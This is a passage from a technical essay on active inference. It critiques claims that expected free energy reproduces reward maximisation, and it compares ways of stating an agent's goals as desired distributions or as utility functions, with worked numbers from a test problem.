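Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this convergence in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They give each state a reward R and make the desired distribution proportional to exp(βR). They assume that the agent knows the rewards and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, infers states exactly, and plans over a finite number of steps. As β goes to infinity, the action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises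 expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent takes the one that maximises the uncertainty of future states minus the ambiguity of observations.

The best sequence of actions is not always the best policy, as in the Reactivity Maze. The standard scheme sums exp(−G) over all plans that begin with a given action, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that this scheme is optimal only when the agent plans one step ahead.

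Sophisticated Inference does not have this limitation. It works backwards from the last step and assumes at each earlier step that the agent will later choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, over any finite number of steps, it coincides in the limit with backward induction, the standard algorithm for finding an optimal policy.

They explain the limit as choosing the actions that put the most probability on the states with the highest reward. This does not follow from the theorem. If the reward in the test problem is log p_des, outcome 3 has the highest reward and only action 2 can produce it, but the theorem selects action 1, which has the higher average reward. The explanation fits the direct proposal better. One also cannot set β to infinity, because the desired distribution would then give outcomes 1 and 2 zero probability, and both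 actions would have infinite risk.

The theorem shows that expected free energy can reproduce reward maximisation, but that is no reason to prefer it to its rivals. Its extra terms drop out because they stay bounded while the reward term grows, and any other bounded terms would drop out too. The divergence rule also reproduces reward maximisation in this limit when states are visible. So would a version of expected free energy that gave information ten times the weight, although in the test problem at t = 1 it would switch to action 1 at a β of about 48 instead of 4.8. The theorem also assumes that the agent already knows how its world works, so it does not cover situations where curiosity about the model would be most useful.

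### One free energy for perception and action

Another possible principle is that perception and action should minimise the same free energy. The direct proposal meets this requirement, unlike the usual form of expected free energy. But the direct proposal does not reward the agent for gaining information, so this principle does not lead to the agent most proponents of active inference want.

Gottwald and Braun see little significance in having a single function. The probabilistic model already contains the variables for both perception and action, and free energy is just a function of that model. We can go further and write an ordinary utility maximiser in the same way. Let V(A) be the average utility of an action, calculated from exact beliefs, and take as the reference function

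φ(X′, S, S′, A) = p0(x, X′, S, S′|A) × p0(A) exp(βV(A))

This reference is fixed because V does not depend on q. If the observation x has the same probability under every action, as in the farmer's case, minimising free energy gives accurate beliefs and makes each action's probability proportional to p0(A) exp(βV(A)). A single free energy can therefore be written for any utility function.

The same action probabilities follow from the second kind of free energy in the title of Gottwald and Braun's article. There, an agent maximises its average utility minus a cost for deliberation:

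(average of V under q) − (1/β) × KL( q(A) || p0(A) )

The cost of deliberation grows as the agent moves away from its habits, and β measures how much deliberation the agent can do. If the total cost has to be the same whether the agent solves a problem in one step or several, it must be a KL divergence. Including this cost justifies the softmax, which expected utility alone does not, because the agent chooses inferior actions when finding the best one would take too much deliberation. With log p_des as the utility and β = 1, action 1 again has a probability of 0.536. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that the approach does not identify the cost in a particular case, and that a single number cannot determine how an agent should trade off time, memory and energy.

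In their 2025 paper on artificial reasoning, Friston and colleagues appeal to optimality instead, describing behaviour based on expected free energy as Bayes-optimal in the senses of both decision theory and optimal experimental design. These two standards conflict in the test problem at t = 1. Action 1 is best under decision theory with log p_des as the utility, while action 2 is best under experimental design because it is the only informative action. An agent using expected free energy chooses action 2. If p_des is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) instead, it chooses action 1 and learns nothing. Both choices are optimal for the sum of the two objectives, but neither theory implies that an agent should add them with equal weight.

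### Distributions or utilities

The remaining question is whether to state goals as a distribution at all. With a finite number of outcomes, doing so does not limit what an agent can want, because any utility function u can be turned into a desired distribution proportional to exp(βu), and taking logarithms turns it back into a utility. This can fail with infinitely many outcomes. For example, an agent that is equally happy with any whole number of paperclips would need a uniform distribution over all whole numbers, which does not exist. Wentworth replies in the LessWrong post that one can leave the distribution unnormalised, because only the differences between outcomes matter. That should suit active inference, since a reference function does not have to sum to one.

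A distribution also contains information that a utility function does not, because each utility function corresponds to a different distribution for every value of β. Changing β does not affect how an agent that maximises expected utility ranks actions, but it can affect the ranking for an agent that follows the divergence rule. A modeller who specifies p_des for the second kind of agent therefore has to decide how sharp it should be as well as which outcomes are better.

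The main attraction of expressing preferences as a distribution is that a modeller can sometimes measure it, for example by recording the blood sugar of healthy animals. But these frequencies don't measure how much a level matters. A level that occurs one time in a thousand has a log-preference of −6.9 whether it is rare because it is fatal or for some harmless reason, while a utility function can give the two cases different values.

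Economists instead try to infer utilities from choices. Inferring p_des this way requires knowing the merge first. Suppose an agent is indifferent between outcome 1 and a coin toss between outcomes 2 and 3, and we already know that p_des makes outcome 3 three times as probable as outcome 2. Under the direct proposal, p_des must then make outcome 1 twice as probable as outcome 2. The ratio is 1.73 if the agent maximises expected log-preference, and 3.46 under the divergence rule. A p_des estimated under one proposal is therefore wrong for another.

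This affects how we should read comparisons that hold p_des fixed, including those on the test problem. There, the direct proposal scores the two actions equally, while expected log-preference scores action 1 higher. If we replace p_des with (0.330, 0.280, 0.390), which is proportional to exp(p_des), expected log-preference also scores them equally, and it ranks every other single gamble over these outcomes as the direct proposal did with the original p_des. The two proposals differ in how they interpret p_des, but in a single decision each can reproduce any ranking the other produces, given a suitable p_des. Neither can reproduce the divergence rule's preference for a coin toss over either of its possible results, whatever p_des the modeller chooses.
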